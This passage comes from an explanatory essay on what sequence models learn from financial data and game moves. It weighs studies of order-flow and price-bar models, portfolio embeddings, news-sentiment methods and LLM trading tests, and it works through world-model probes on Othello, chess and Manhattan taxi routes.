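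TradeFM, a network built by Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues, is much larger. To test whether it could generate realistic trading, they passed the orders it produced through a simulated exchange. The resulting prices had several known features of real ones. Extreme movements were more common than a bell curve would predict, volatile periods came in clusters, and past returns were almost no help in predicting the direction of the next one. TradeFM's distribution of returns was two to three times closer to the real one than that of a standard statistical model of bursty trading, though the statistical model matched the gap between buying and selling prices slightly better. These tests show that the output looks realistic, but not what the network represents.

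TradeFM's training data also included sequences of orders from individual market participants, with a marker to distinguish them from sequences for the whole market. This is the closest any of these systems comes to modelling a single person or firm. In a modest test of the marker, Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues found that the generated orders varied less in size and timing when it was set to "participant" than when it was set to "market".

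### From predicting orders to predicting prices

Learning to predict the next order can help a model forecast prices. In *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, Shabashev (2026) pretrained a 300-million-weight network on orders from two cryptocurrency exchanges, then fine-tuned it to forecast the price of Bitcoin 0.2 to 30 seconds ahead. At 0.2 seconds, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual price changes. A strong conventional method, which combines many small decision trees and uses researcher-designed features, reached 0.39. Of two networks trained from scratch on the forecasting task, the smaller reached 0.19, and the other, which was the same size as the pretrained network, did no better than chance. The fine-tuned network kept its lead over the conventional method in four later test periods, up to twelve days after it was last trained.

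This is transfer between closely related tasks, since both use the same exchanges, the same kind of data and nearly the same moment. The network's advantage faded within seconds, and at 30 seconds its correlation was −0.09 (margin of error ±0.19). The predicted movements were also smaller than the cost of trading on them.

Lower loss on the original task didn't reliably mean better forecasts. When Shabashev pretrained on orders that were 15 days more recent, the loss in predicting the next order fell by 0.54 nats, but the correlation of the price forecasts rose by only 0.005. Using 3.9 times as much data reduced the loss by only 0.16 nats but raised the correlation by 0.012. These results suggest that much of what lowers the loss has little to do with future prices. Each comparison involves only one pair of pretrained networks, though, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

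The network also reads only 1,024 tokens at a time, which for Bitcoin covers a few seconds. A war or an election can affect what happens in those seconds, but the input is too short to cover either event from beginning to end.

### Price bars and longer horizons

*Kronos* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses data that cover longer periods. Each item is a price bar, which gives the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the amount traded over an interval of between a minute and a week. A separate network compresses each bar into a 20-bit code. The main network predicts the first half of the next code, which gives a rough outline of the bar, and then the second half, which adds detail.

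Kronos improved price forecasts by 93 percent over the best general-purpose forecasting model and by 87 percent over the best model trained from scratch for the task. These figures compare rank correlations, which are 1 when the predicted order of outcomes is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. They are relative gains over very low scores. The smallest Kronos model had a rank correlation of 0.025 for price series. Its return forecasts had an ordinary correlation of 0.067 with actual returns, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in returns. It did better at forecasting volatility, with an R² of 0.25.

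Small correlations can still be valuable to an investor who spreads bets over many shares. In a simulation with Chinese shares, Kronos earned higher excess returns than the models Shi and colleagues compared it with. But Kronos leaves over 99 percent of the variation in returns unexplained, which gives little reason to think it has reconstructed the events behind them. This doesn't prove that it hasn't, because some of the unexplained variation is unpredictable even in principle.

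The general-purpose forecasting models in the comparison had trained on time series from many fields, and for most of them less than one percent of that data was financial. They often did worse on financial tasks than models trained from scratch for those tasks. So broad training in predicting numbers didn't reliably transfer even to prices.

### What "general" means in these studies

These papers borrow words from research on language. Kronos's full title refers to the "language" of financial markets, and Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues write of a "universal grammar" of market activity. Both groups mean that a market produces sequences with regular patterns that recur in other markets, and they test for generality in that sense.

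| Model | Weights | Training data | Most distant test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acero | 14.2 million (main size) | simulated orders | Nasdaq orders from one day in 2012 |
| *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* | 8.2 million | orders in eight American stocks | two other American stocks |
| Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues | 524 million | 10.7 billion tokens from over 9,000 American stocks | Chinese and Japanese stocks |
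| Shabashev | 300 million | 2.76 billion tokens from two cryptocurrency exchanges | Ether and Solana, after fine-tuning on Bitcoin |
| Shi and colleagues | 25 to 499 million | 12 billion price bars from 45 exchanges | stock exchanges in Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan |

Some of these tests are demanding. TradeFM's predictions became only moderately worse on Chinese exchanges, which limit how far a share can move in a day, and on Japanese ones, which use batch auctions. Other tests are less demanding than they appear. The pretraining data for Shabashev's network included Ether and Solana orders, so only the forecasting task was new for those currencies. All the studies tested their models on prices or orders, so none offers evidence of transfer to text or to questions about people.

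### Learning about companies from portfolios

Investors' portfolios contain more information about people's judgements than a stream of anonymous orders does. Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues (2025), in *Asset Embeddings*, used the holdings of American investment funds from 2005 to 2022. Their basic model is

hᵢₐ = λᵢ · xₐ + δᵢ + δₐ + εᵢₐ

where hᵢₐ is the logarithm of the amount that investor i holds in company a. The list of numbers xₐ is the company's embedding, and λᵢ describes how strongly the investor favours each of the features it represents. The terms δᵢ and δₐ adjust for differences between investors, such as wealth, and between companies, and εᵢₐ is whatever remains. If funds with different strategies tend to hold two companies in similar proportions, the companies will have similar embeddings.

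The researchers also trained transformers on the same data. They listed the companies in each portfolio from largest holding to smallest, like words in a sentence, then hid one company and trained the network to name it. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Reveals What Investors Really Think About Stocks* (2025) reports that they held out 10 percent of the portfolios for testing and used no text or price histories in training.

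With four numbers per company, the embeddings explained over 50 percent of the differences in how investors value companies relative to one another, compared with 15 percent for four standard accounting and market measures. With 128 numbers, they explained over 70 percent. But a six-number version did slightly worse than a standard set of factors at explaining which shares move together.

Embeddings of companies from OpenAI's and Cohere's language models did poorly on the same tests. Gabaix and colleagues point out that a text embedding may represent Apple as a fruit as well as a technology company. The portfolio model, by contrast, uses "Apple" only as an arbitrary label, and it would have learned the same things if the researchers had replaced every company's name with a number. It can place Apple close to companies that investors treat similarly, but it has no information about what Apple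 sells.

Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings have no direct economic interpretation. To interpret them, they gave a language model transcripts of earnings calls from a group of similar companies and asked it to describe what the companies had in common. The portfolios show only which companies investors hold together, although Chicago Booth Review concludes that portfolio decisions reveal "not just what investors own, but why they own it". The explanation came from the language model, which had already been trained on text, and the shared traits it described may or may not be why anyone bought the companies.

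## How much language stock returns can teach

Unlike the price-only predictors in the previous section, a news-and-returns predictor reads words, but it is trained only to predict returns. The example of the four headlines left open how much of a return anyone can predict and whether single words predict it nearly as well as whole sentences.

### The information in a return

We can convert the accuracy of a forecast into bits. If forecasts and returns follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a forecast that explains a share R² of the variation in returns carries

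I = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits of information about each return. A forecast that explains nothing carries none, and one that explains three-quarters of the variation carries one bit.

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared machine-learning methods for forecasting the returns of American stocks. Decision trees and neural networks did best, and the best network had an R² of about 0.4 percent for monthly returns outside its training data. By the formula, that is 0.0029 bits per stock per month. Someone using such forecasts to guess whether a stock would do better or worse than its average would be right about 52 percent of the time. The example of the four headlines assumed more predictability, since a forecast of 60 percent instead of 50 is worth 0.029 bits, ten times as much.

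The data cover 60 years, with about 6,200 stocks in an average month, or 4.5 million stock-months. At 0.0029 bits each, the total is about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes.

For text, we can use the network behind the sentiment unit mentioned earlier. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews, and it reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. A predictor using only character frequencies would have a loss of at least 4 bits per byte on English, about 2.9 bits more. One character of a review therefore gave the network about as much information as a thousand monthly returns. All 4.5 million stock-months together carry about as much information as 4,500 characters of reviews, or roughly 800 words.

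This estimate could be too low or too high. The R² of 0.4 percent is what one group's methods achieved, and better forecasts may be possible. *Predicting individual stock returns using optimized neural networks* (Song, 2019), a master's thesis, reports 0.80 percent for a similar task, which would double the total. Both studies forecast from company data, such as past returns and accounting measures, so they don't measure what news can predict. On the other hand, stocks tend to move together, so 4.5 million stock-months contain fewer than 4.5 million independent examples.

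Returns on the day of the news carry more information than later returns. Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, scored news articles as good or bad for a company and measured how well the scores matched its returns on different days. They report a Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return divided by its volatility, usually stated per year. A portfolio that bought stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 4.21 on the day after the news and 11.08 on the day of the news. Nobody could have earned the same-day figure, because the price often moved before the article appeared. The Sharpe ratio grows roughly in proportion to the correlation between scores and returns, and the information grows with the square of that correlation, so same-day returns carried about seven times as much information as next-day returns.

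Even a very generous allowance for this leaves a wide gap. Ke and colleagues had 7.4 million articles with usable returns. Suppose an article could explain 5 percent of the variation in the return around its publication.

| What the system predicts | Bits per item | Items | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly returns, R² of 0.4 percent | 0.0029 | 4.5 million stock-months | 13,000 |
| Monthly returns, R² of 0.8 percent | 0.0058 | 4.5 million stock-months | 26,000 |
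| Returns around news, supposing an R² of 5 percent | 0.037 | 7.4 million articles | 270,000 |
| Text of product reviews | 2.9 | 38 billion bytes | 110 billion |

Other market quantities are easier to predict than returns. Kronos reached an R² of 0.25 for volatility, which corresponds to 0.21 bits per observation. But a model can forecast much of volatility from recent prices without any text, so those bits do little to teach it language.

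The totals act as a limit on what a system can learn. Suppose we have to send someone the whole list of returns, and good forecasts shorten the message by 13,000 bits. The recipient can use the forecasts only if we also send whatever the predictor has learned. If that takes more than 13,000 bits to write down, we end up sending more than if we had made no forecasts. Statisticians call this way of judging a predictor the principle of minimum description length. Neural network training doesn't explicitly count these extra bits, but a network that absorbs much more detail than the data support will mostly have memorised noise.

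Ke and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 39,673 words. Marking 50 of them as good for prices and 50 as bad takes about 1,100 bits, which the budget easily covers. Giving every word a ten-bit description of its meaning would take about 400,000 bits, more than even the generous estimate allows, and grammar would add more. A recipient who already knows English needs far fewer bits, because we only have to explain which kinds of news raise prices. This is much of the advantage of starting from a language model.

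The budget applies only to what a system can learn from returns. A system that also has to predict the words of the articles can learn from them too, as Radford's network learned from reviews, but a news-and-returns predictor, as defined here, isn't trained to predict those words.

### Learning words from returns

Ke and colleagues' method, SESTM (Sentiment Extraction via Screening and Topic Modeling), is a good example of what returns teach, because anyone can inspect what it has learned. It uses no neural network and no existing list of positive and negative words. "Sentiment" here means only whatever in the article correlates with a rise or fall in the stock's price.

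The method assumes that each article i has an unobserved score pᵢ between 0 (as bad as possible for the company) and 1 (as good as possible). Two equations connect this latent variable to the data. The first is for the return yᵢ:

P(yᵢ > 0) = g(pᵢ)

where g is any function that increases with pᵢ. Better news makes a positive return more likely, but the equation doesn't specify by how much. The second is for the words:

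dᵢ ~ Multinomial(sᵢ, pᵢO₊ + (1 − pᵢ)O₋)

Here dᵢ lists how often each "charged" word occurs in the article, and sᵢ is the total number of charged words. O₊ gives the frequency of each charged word in the best possible news, and O₋ gives the same for the worst. If an article has a score of 0.7, the method treats its charged words as random draws from a mixture of 70 percent O₊ and 30 percent O₋. All other words are neutral, and the method ignores them.

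Training has to find the charged words and their frequencies, after which the method can score new articles. It does this in three steps.

First, the method screens the vocabulary. For each word, it calculates what share of the articles containing that word came with a positive return. About half of all articles came with a positive return, so a neutral word should have a share near 0.5. If "shortfall" appeared in 10,000 articles and 4,000 of them came with a positive return, its share would be 0.4 and it would count as negative. The method keeps the words furthest from the average, up to 100 on each side, and drops rare words because their shares are unreliable.

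The second step estimates O₊ and O₋. The true scores are unknown, so the method ranks the training articles by return and uses each article's rank as a rough score. The article with the highest return gets 1, and one in the middle gets 0.5. A regression of word frequencies on these scores then gives the two lists.

In the third step, the method scores a new article by finding the value of p that makes its charged words most likely. Suppose that "repurchase" makes up 3 percent of charged words in the best news and 1 percent in the worst, and that these percentages are reversed for "shortfall". An article with two uses of "repurchase" and one of "shortfall" would score 0.83. But three words are weak evidence, so the method adds a penalty, λ log(p(1 − p)), that pulls scores towards 0.5. With λ = 1, the smallest value that Ke and colleagues tried, the score falls to 0.54. Because the same penalty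 applies to every article, it has little effect on which articles rank highest.

Ke and colleagues trained their method on Dow Jones Newswires articles, each paired with the company's stock return over three days, from the day before publication to the day after. They retrained it each year, 17 times in all. It rated "shortfall", "disappointing", "downgrade", "tumble", "blame", "hurt", "plunge" and "slowdown" as negative every time. The most stable positive words were "undervalue", "repurchase", "surge", "beat", "surpass", "jump", "benign", "upward" and "climb".

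Some of these words reflect knowledge of finance. A repurchase, in which a company buys back its own shares, isn't obviously good or bad in everyday English. Of the nine positive words, only "surpass" is listed as positive in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, which researchers compiled for financial texts.

Words like "surge", "jump", "tumble" and "plunge" are simpler to explain, because journalists often use them to report what a share price has just done, and the three-day training window includes that move. SESTM's scores also matched returns on the day before publication, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.98. Ke and colleagues conclude that much of the daily news repeats what investors already know. In a narrow sense, a model may learn the meaning of "surge" quite well from returns, because the data include the price moves it refers to, though they don't include what "blame" refers to.

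### What the word list earned

Ke and colleagues tested SESTM on news from 2004 to 2020, always training it on earlier articles. Each day, a trading strategy based on its scores bought the 50 stocks with the best scores and sold short the 50 with the worst, meaning it sold borrowed shares to profit if their prices fell. They compared SESTM with two simpler word-based methods and with news-sentiment scores from RavenPack, a leading vendor that uses undisclosed language-processing methods on the same newswires.

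| Source of the news score | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts in each stock | Sharpe ratio, more in larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| SESTM | 4.21 | 1.24 |
| RavenPack | 3.26 | 0.73 |
| An earlier method that learned word weights from returns | 2.92 | 0.79 |
| Loughran-McDonald dictionary | 2.32 | 0.86 |

These figures leave out trading costs, which are high because the strategy replaces about 94 percent of its holdings daily. When Ke and colleagues deducted costs and slowed the trading to reduce them, the best Sharpe ratio was 1.05. Much of the gain also came from small companies, whose prices react more slowly to news. On the first day, the average gain was 0.46 percent for small stocks and 0.11 percent for large ones.

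SESTM's lead over RavenPack shows that a score fitted to returns can predict returns better than a commercial one, but not that SESTM understands the articles better. A portfolio that divided its money equally among the four methods had a Sharpe ratio of 5.28, so the other methods, including the handmade dictionary, picked up useful information from the articles that SESTM missed.

### What the word list leaves out

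SESTM ignores word order. An article saying that a repurchase will make up for a shortfall gets the same score as one saying that a shortfall has ended a repurchase. Before training, Ke and colleagues also delete proper nouns, numbers and very common words, using a standard list that includes "not". This removes most negation, along with information about who did what to whom and how much money was involved. If "fraud" were a charged word, the headline about the court that threw out the fraud case would count as bad news. SESTM would fail the test of language understanding proposed at the start, which was meant to detect this kind of mistake.

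This failure is partly by design, since a method that discards word order can't learn syntax, however much syntax would help it predict returns. To test whether some word order would help, Ke and colleagues added 56,812 two-word phrases to the vocabulary. The method selected some sensible ones, such as "fall short", "take longer" and "stock repurchase". But there was no clear gain, as the Sharpe ratio fell from 4.21 to 4.07 with equal amounts in each stock and rose from 1.24 to 1.46 with more in larger companies. Two-word phrases capture very little of grammar, so this result doesn't show how much a method that parsed whole sentences would gain. It does suggest that a method trained on returns gains little from adding two-word phrases to single words.

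Stock returns are also noisy, so a system needs many examples of a construction to learn its effect. Suppose a construction such as "throws out" followed by an accusation raises the chance of a positive return from 50 to 52 percent. It would have to appear in about 2,500 articles for the effect to be two standard errors above chance. A system that tests tens of thousands of words and phrases needs a stricter threshold, because about one in twenty useless candidates would pass at two standard errors. At four standard errors, the construction would have to appear in 10,000 articles, or 400 if it raised the chance to 60 percent. A return-trained system can therefore learn the tone of common words and perhaps a few strong phrases, but most sentences contain combinations of words that appear in far fewer articles.

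A neural network that read whole sentences could apply what it learned from one construction to similar ones, so it would need fewer examples. But it would still have to learn from returns which constructions are similar, and returns contain too little information for it to learn much of that.

### The sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues also trained their network from scratch on a narrow objective. The data were narrow too, consisting only of 82 million product reviews, and none of the reviews were labeled as positive or negative.

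To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activity as it read a set of film reviews. The probe relied heavily on one of the network's 4,096 units. With a suitable threshold, that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together. As described earlier, changing the unit's value also changed the tone of the text the network wrote.

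Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why the network stored sentiment so neatly, but they suggest that sentiment helps it predict the rest of a review. A customer who begins with a complaint is likely to go on complaining, so a network that has recognised the mood will better predict hundreds of later characters. A stock return gives a model only one value to predict per article, whereas predicting text trains it to recognise sentiment many times over, along with the spelling, grammar and subject matter needed to do so.

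The accuracy on IMDB is not strong evidence of a grasp of syntax, because an earlier method that counted words and short phrases reached 91.87 percent on the same reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a harder test, designed for models that work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. There, the network's representation reached 91.8 percent, against a previous best of 90.2. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat all earlier results, and about a dozen to match some of them. SESTM, by contrast, used millions of labelled articles to find a few hundred words. The tasks differ, and a reviewer's mood is much clearer than the effect of news on a share price, but the comparison shows how few labels a system may need once it has learned to represent the text.

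The training data also limited the network's knowledge. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it did slightly worse than a method based on counting phrases (95.22 against 95.64 percent). It did much worse than other methods at judging how closely two descriptions of a picture or video were related. Radford and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a model trained on product reviews to represent the exact content of a caption. So training on text can produce general language understanding only if the text covers the subjects and uses in question.

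### Whether better reading improves the forecasts

If market returns strongly rewarded language understanding, models that understood language better should earn more from the same news. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* makes this comparison directly, using two new series of language models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and four existing models. Each new series has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on earlier text to keep out information about later events. The existing models are Llama 3.1, a much larger general model from Meta; BERT, an older general model from Google; FinBERT, which was trained on financial text; and StoriesLM, which was trained on news articles published up to 1963.

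The language test was GLUE, a set of eight tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. The market test used headlines from 2008 to 2023 to pick stocks for the next day, buying the 10% with the best forecasts and shorting the 10% with the worst.

| Model | Weights | GLUE score | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 86.3 | 4.90 |
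| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 84.7 to 85.5 | 4.80 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.5 | 4.18 |
| StoriesLM | 110 million | 79.4 | 3.42 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 76.4 | 3.86 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | 75.4 to 75.6 | 4.48 |

The GLUE ranges for the two Chrono models give the scores of their 1999 and 2024 versions. The paper concludes that better language understanding brings considerable economic gains. The top of the table supports this, since the two models with the best Sharpe ratios are among the three with the best language scores. ChronoBERT's advantage over BERT, FinBERT and StoriesLM was also statistically significant.

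But ChronoGPT had the lowest language score and the third-best Sharpe ratio. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.6, which could easily arise by chance with only six models. GLUE may also understate ChronoGPT's language ability, because models that process text only from left to right tend to do worse on this kind of test. And StoriesLM differs from the others in more than comprehension, because its training text ends in 1963 and would be missing much of the vocabulary of modern business.

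Using a larger model helped little. Llama 3.1 has more than 50 times as many weights as ChronoBERT, but the difference in their Sharpe ratios was not statistically significant. Knowledge of current affairs also seems to have mattered little. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT wrongly filled in "Roosevelt" as the president inaugurated after the 1992 election. Yet all the yearly versions performed similarly, even though most of the test news was from long after 1999. The forecasts may depend mainly on recognising a headline's tone and type, which doesn't change much from year to year.

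SESTM's Sharpe ratio of 4.21 is close to BERT's 4.18. The two ratios come from different years and different portfolios, and SESTM used whole articles instead of headlines, so the similar ratios don't show that the methods are equally good. Still, if full comprehension were much more useful than a list of words, we would expect a larger gap.

The comparison of language models used returns only to fit a regression from embeddings to returns, so returns taught the models no language. The regression has one coefficient for each number in the embedding. A FinBERT embedding has 768 numbers, so a budget of 13,000 bits would allow about 17 bits per coefficient. Spread over FinBERT's 110 million weights, the same budget would allow one bit for every 8,500 weights.

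Even a small network trained on top of a language model needs enough returns to learn from. In *Bridging the Gap Between Natural Language and Market Dynamics*, Jeong, Jung and Leung (2026) trained such a network on FinBERT embeddings to judge whether two news items had drawn similar market reactions. They used 12,000 items for training and validation. On new pairs, the network scored about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The embeddings it produced improved forecasts of closing prices for five large technology companies, but since the network had barely learned its task, the improvement may have come from something else, such as shrinking each embedding from 768 numbers to 64.

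Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, report much stronger results. They adapted OPT, an open language model from Meta, to predict whether a stock would beat the market over the day of an article and the two days after it. It was right 74.4 percent of the time, and a trading strategy based on its scores had a Sharpe ratio of 3.05 after costs. OPT did better than BERT, FinBERT and the Loughran-McDonald dictionary. But an accuracy of 74.4 percent would mean about 0.18 bits per article, some 60 times the monthly figure from Gu and colleagues. Part of the difference is that the three days include the day of publication. The test may also have been too easy. Kirtac and Germano chose the test articles at random instead of taking the most recent ones, so the training and test sets could contain different articles about the same event, with the same return.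 They removed near-duplicates, but that doesn't prevent this overlap. Their OPT model was also about eight times the size of their BERT model, so the comparison doesn't isolate language understanding.

### Whether extra reasoning pays

Newer language models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which helps in mathematics and programming. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether this helps in trading. They gave DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the same 100 large American stocks on 241 days in 2024 and asked them to score each stock's prospects for the next five trading days. They varied only how much each model reasoned. Each resulting strategy bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, sold short the ten lowest-scoring, and paid 0.1 percent on every trade.

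The study tested three models on three kinds of input: market figures, news with company names, and news with the names and other identifying details removed. For each of the nine combinations, it compared a low level of reasoning with little or none, and found no reliable benefit. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percent a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.20, so the study doesn't rule out an effect. The estimates are imprecise because, although the models made over 800,000 predictions, there were only 241 days of returns to compare, and returns on a single day are mostly noise.

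Chen and Wang then repeated the test three times on 48 of the days. When DeepSeek was given news without names, extra reasoning reduced returns by 0.09 percent a day, and the confidence interval excluded zero. For GPT with the same input, the effect was positive in one run and negative in the other two. Chen and Wang cite two other studies that also found no clear trading benefit from reasoning.

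Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily improve comprehension, since a model may have understood the news fully at its first reading and had nothing useful to add. The study also covers only one year and large companies, whose prices reflect news fastest, and none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. But although the models could read and discuss the news far better than SESTM, most of the portfolios lost money after costs, with or without extra reasoning.

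Human readers have also had trouble predicting returns from news. According to Chicago Booth's *Text-Reading Machines Can Predict Share Prices*, the economist Alfred Cowles classified *Wall Street Journal* pieces as bullish, bearish or neutral in 1933. A portfolio based on his classification would have trailed the market by more than 3 percent a year from 1902 to 1929. Cowles understood the articles, but other investors could read them too, and prices already reflected much of what they said.

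Competition between investors therefore affects what a predictor can learn. A predictor trained on returns from the day of the news is rewarded for understanding an article as other investors do. If it is trained on later returns instead, it is rewarded only for finding what those investors missed or were slow to act on, which is a much smaller part of the article's meaning.

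## Games, taxi routes and orbits: when a sequence model learns the rules behind its data

Board games, street maps and planetary orbits have known rules, as Acero's artificial markets do. Researchers can train a network only on sequences from one of these domains and then check whether it has learned the rules.

### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but the colours are harder to work out because a disc can change colour many times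 in a game.

The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the game starts with discs on the other four). Nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. The researchers trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the move that the random-game network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship network and 93.29 percent for an untrained one. To test for memorisation, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

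They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4 percent at best, compared with 26.7 percent on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, had an error rate of only 1.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent on the untrained network.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work on the same network when they are trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The rules are the same for both players, so this is a more convenient way to represent the board. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher guessed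 the wrong representation.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions then fit the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, it wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, against 2.68 without the alteration. The method also worked for 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors against 2.59. A network that had only memorised common sequences of moves would have had no sequence leading to those boards.

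Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the main finding with other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy, using a method that doesn't need labelled examples.

### Estimating a chess player's skill

The championship network did worse than the one trained on random games. The best probe misread 9.4 percent of squares, and attempts to alter the board inside a network trained on human games worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human Othello games. He trained a network with 50 million weights on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games. The network read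 each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

The chess model's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time. It scored 64 percent against the lowest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with draws counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe on the model identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

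Karvonen also erased pieces from the network's internal board. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the network's activity, without changing the text of the game. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. The method was not perfectly precise, and in one example it blurred the positions of nearby pawns.

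Human games reflect the players' skill, a latent variable that random games lack. Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict the next move better if it estimates how strong the players are. Chess players have numerical ratings, and Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Exact ratings were harder to predict. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network, and most players in the data were within a range of only 350 points.

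The network's estimate of the players' skill affects how well it plays. Karvonen took the network's average activity in games between strong players, subtracted its average in games between weak players, and added the difference to the network's activity while it played Stockfish. In ordinary games, this raised its score from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting the difference instead lowered it to 11.9 percent. The increase was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, from 16.7 to 43.2 percent.

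The likely reason is that the random moves looked like bad play. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of those games as low-skill, so the network predicted the kind of moves weak players make. It could play better, but it was trained to predict moves, not to win. A researcher who saw only the 16.7 percent score might have concluded that the network couldn't handle unfamiliar positions.

So a network can learn something about people from an objective that doesn't mention them, as Acero's network did with the mix of traders. But the chess network learned only a limited amount about its players. Its skill estimate describes how good the moves are, and the estimate was also low when a random generator chose the moves. Theory of mind would require more, such as predicting that a player will fall into a trap because she hasn't noticed a bishop. Karvonen didn't test for anything like this.

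### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged networks by their outputs instead of their internal activity. They trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The networks learned to give valid directions between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the street map that the directions implied. The result was a tangle, which *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a later study of the same kind of network, compares to spaghetti.

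A network can give good directions and still imply an impossible map. Most tests can miss this because they check only the next step. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways, so a network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. One network, trained on random walks through the city, passed this test every time when the researchers compared only the next turn, but only half the time when they compared longer continuations.

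Detours are a more practical test. The researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones and checked whether it could still reach the destination. A taxi network that gave good directions under normal conditions often failed after these changes. The researchers also replaced some of the two Othello networks' predicted moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately.

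The training data probably explain much of this difference. Random games reach a wide range of positions, including ones no sensible player would allow, whereas expert games cover only a small part of what the rules permit. Acero found something similar in simulated markets, where variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. But there were also far more random games than championship games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

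In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* challenged the conclusion that the taxi networks lacked a map. Its analysis of the internal activity of a network trained on random walks found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. According to the study, bad directions can come from a bad map or from faults in the mechanisms that track the taxi's position and choose a route. Reconstructing a map from the network's outputs can't reveal which of these is the cause. Similarly, the chess network that scored poorly after random openings had knowledge that its behaviour didn't show.

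Whether the map or the navigation is at fault matters for deciding how to improve the network. If the map is already there, more data about streets may not help, but a different training objective might. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained taxi networks to predict several future tokens on shortest routes, and reports that they coped better when 1 percent of turns were forced detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes also training the network to predict its own next internal state. Both changes fit the earlier point that predicting one token ahead doesn't guarantee a full summary of the situation.

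### The inductive bias probe

Knowing the rules should help with more than one task. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity can use it to predict orbits, calculate forces or estimate a star's mass. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test they call an inductive bias probe. A system's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when a few examples fit many patterns. A network that has learned the rules of a domain should tend to learn patterns that follow those rules.

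The simplest case they studied is an agent that moves along a line of five positions. Each token tells it to go right, go left or stay, and it starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers first trained a network to predict the next token in such sequences. The probe then has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of 100 sequences, each labelled according to its final position.
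2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset.
3. Record the labels that the fine-tuned copy gives to sequences outside the dataset.
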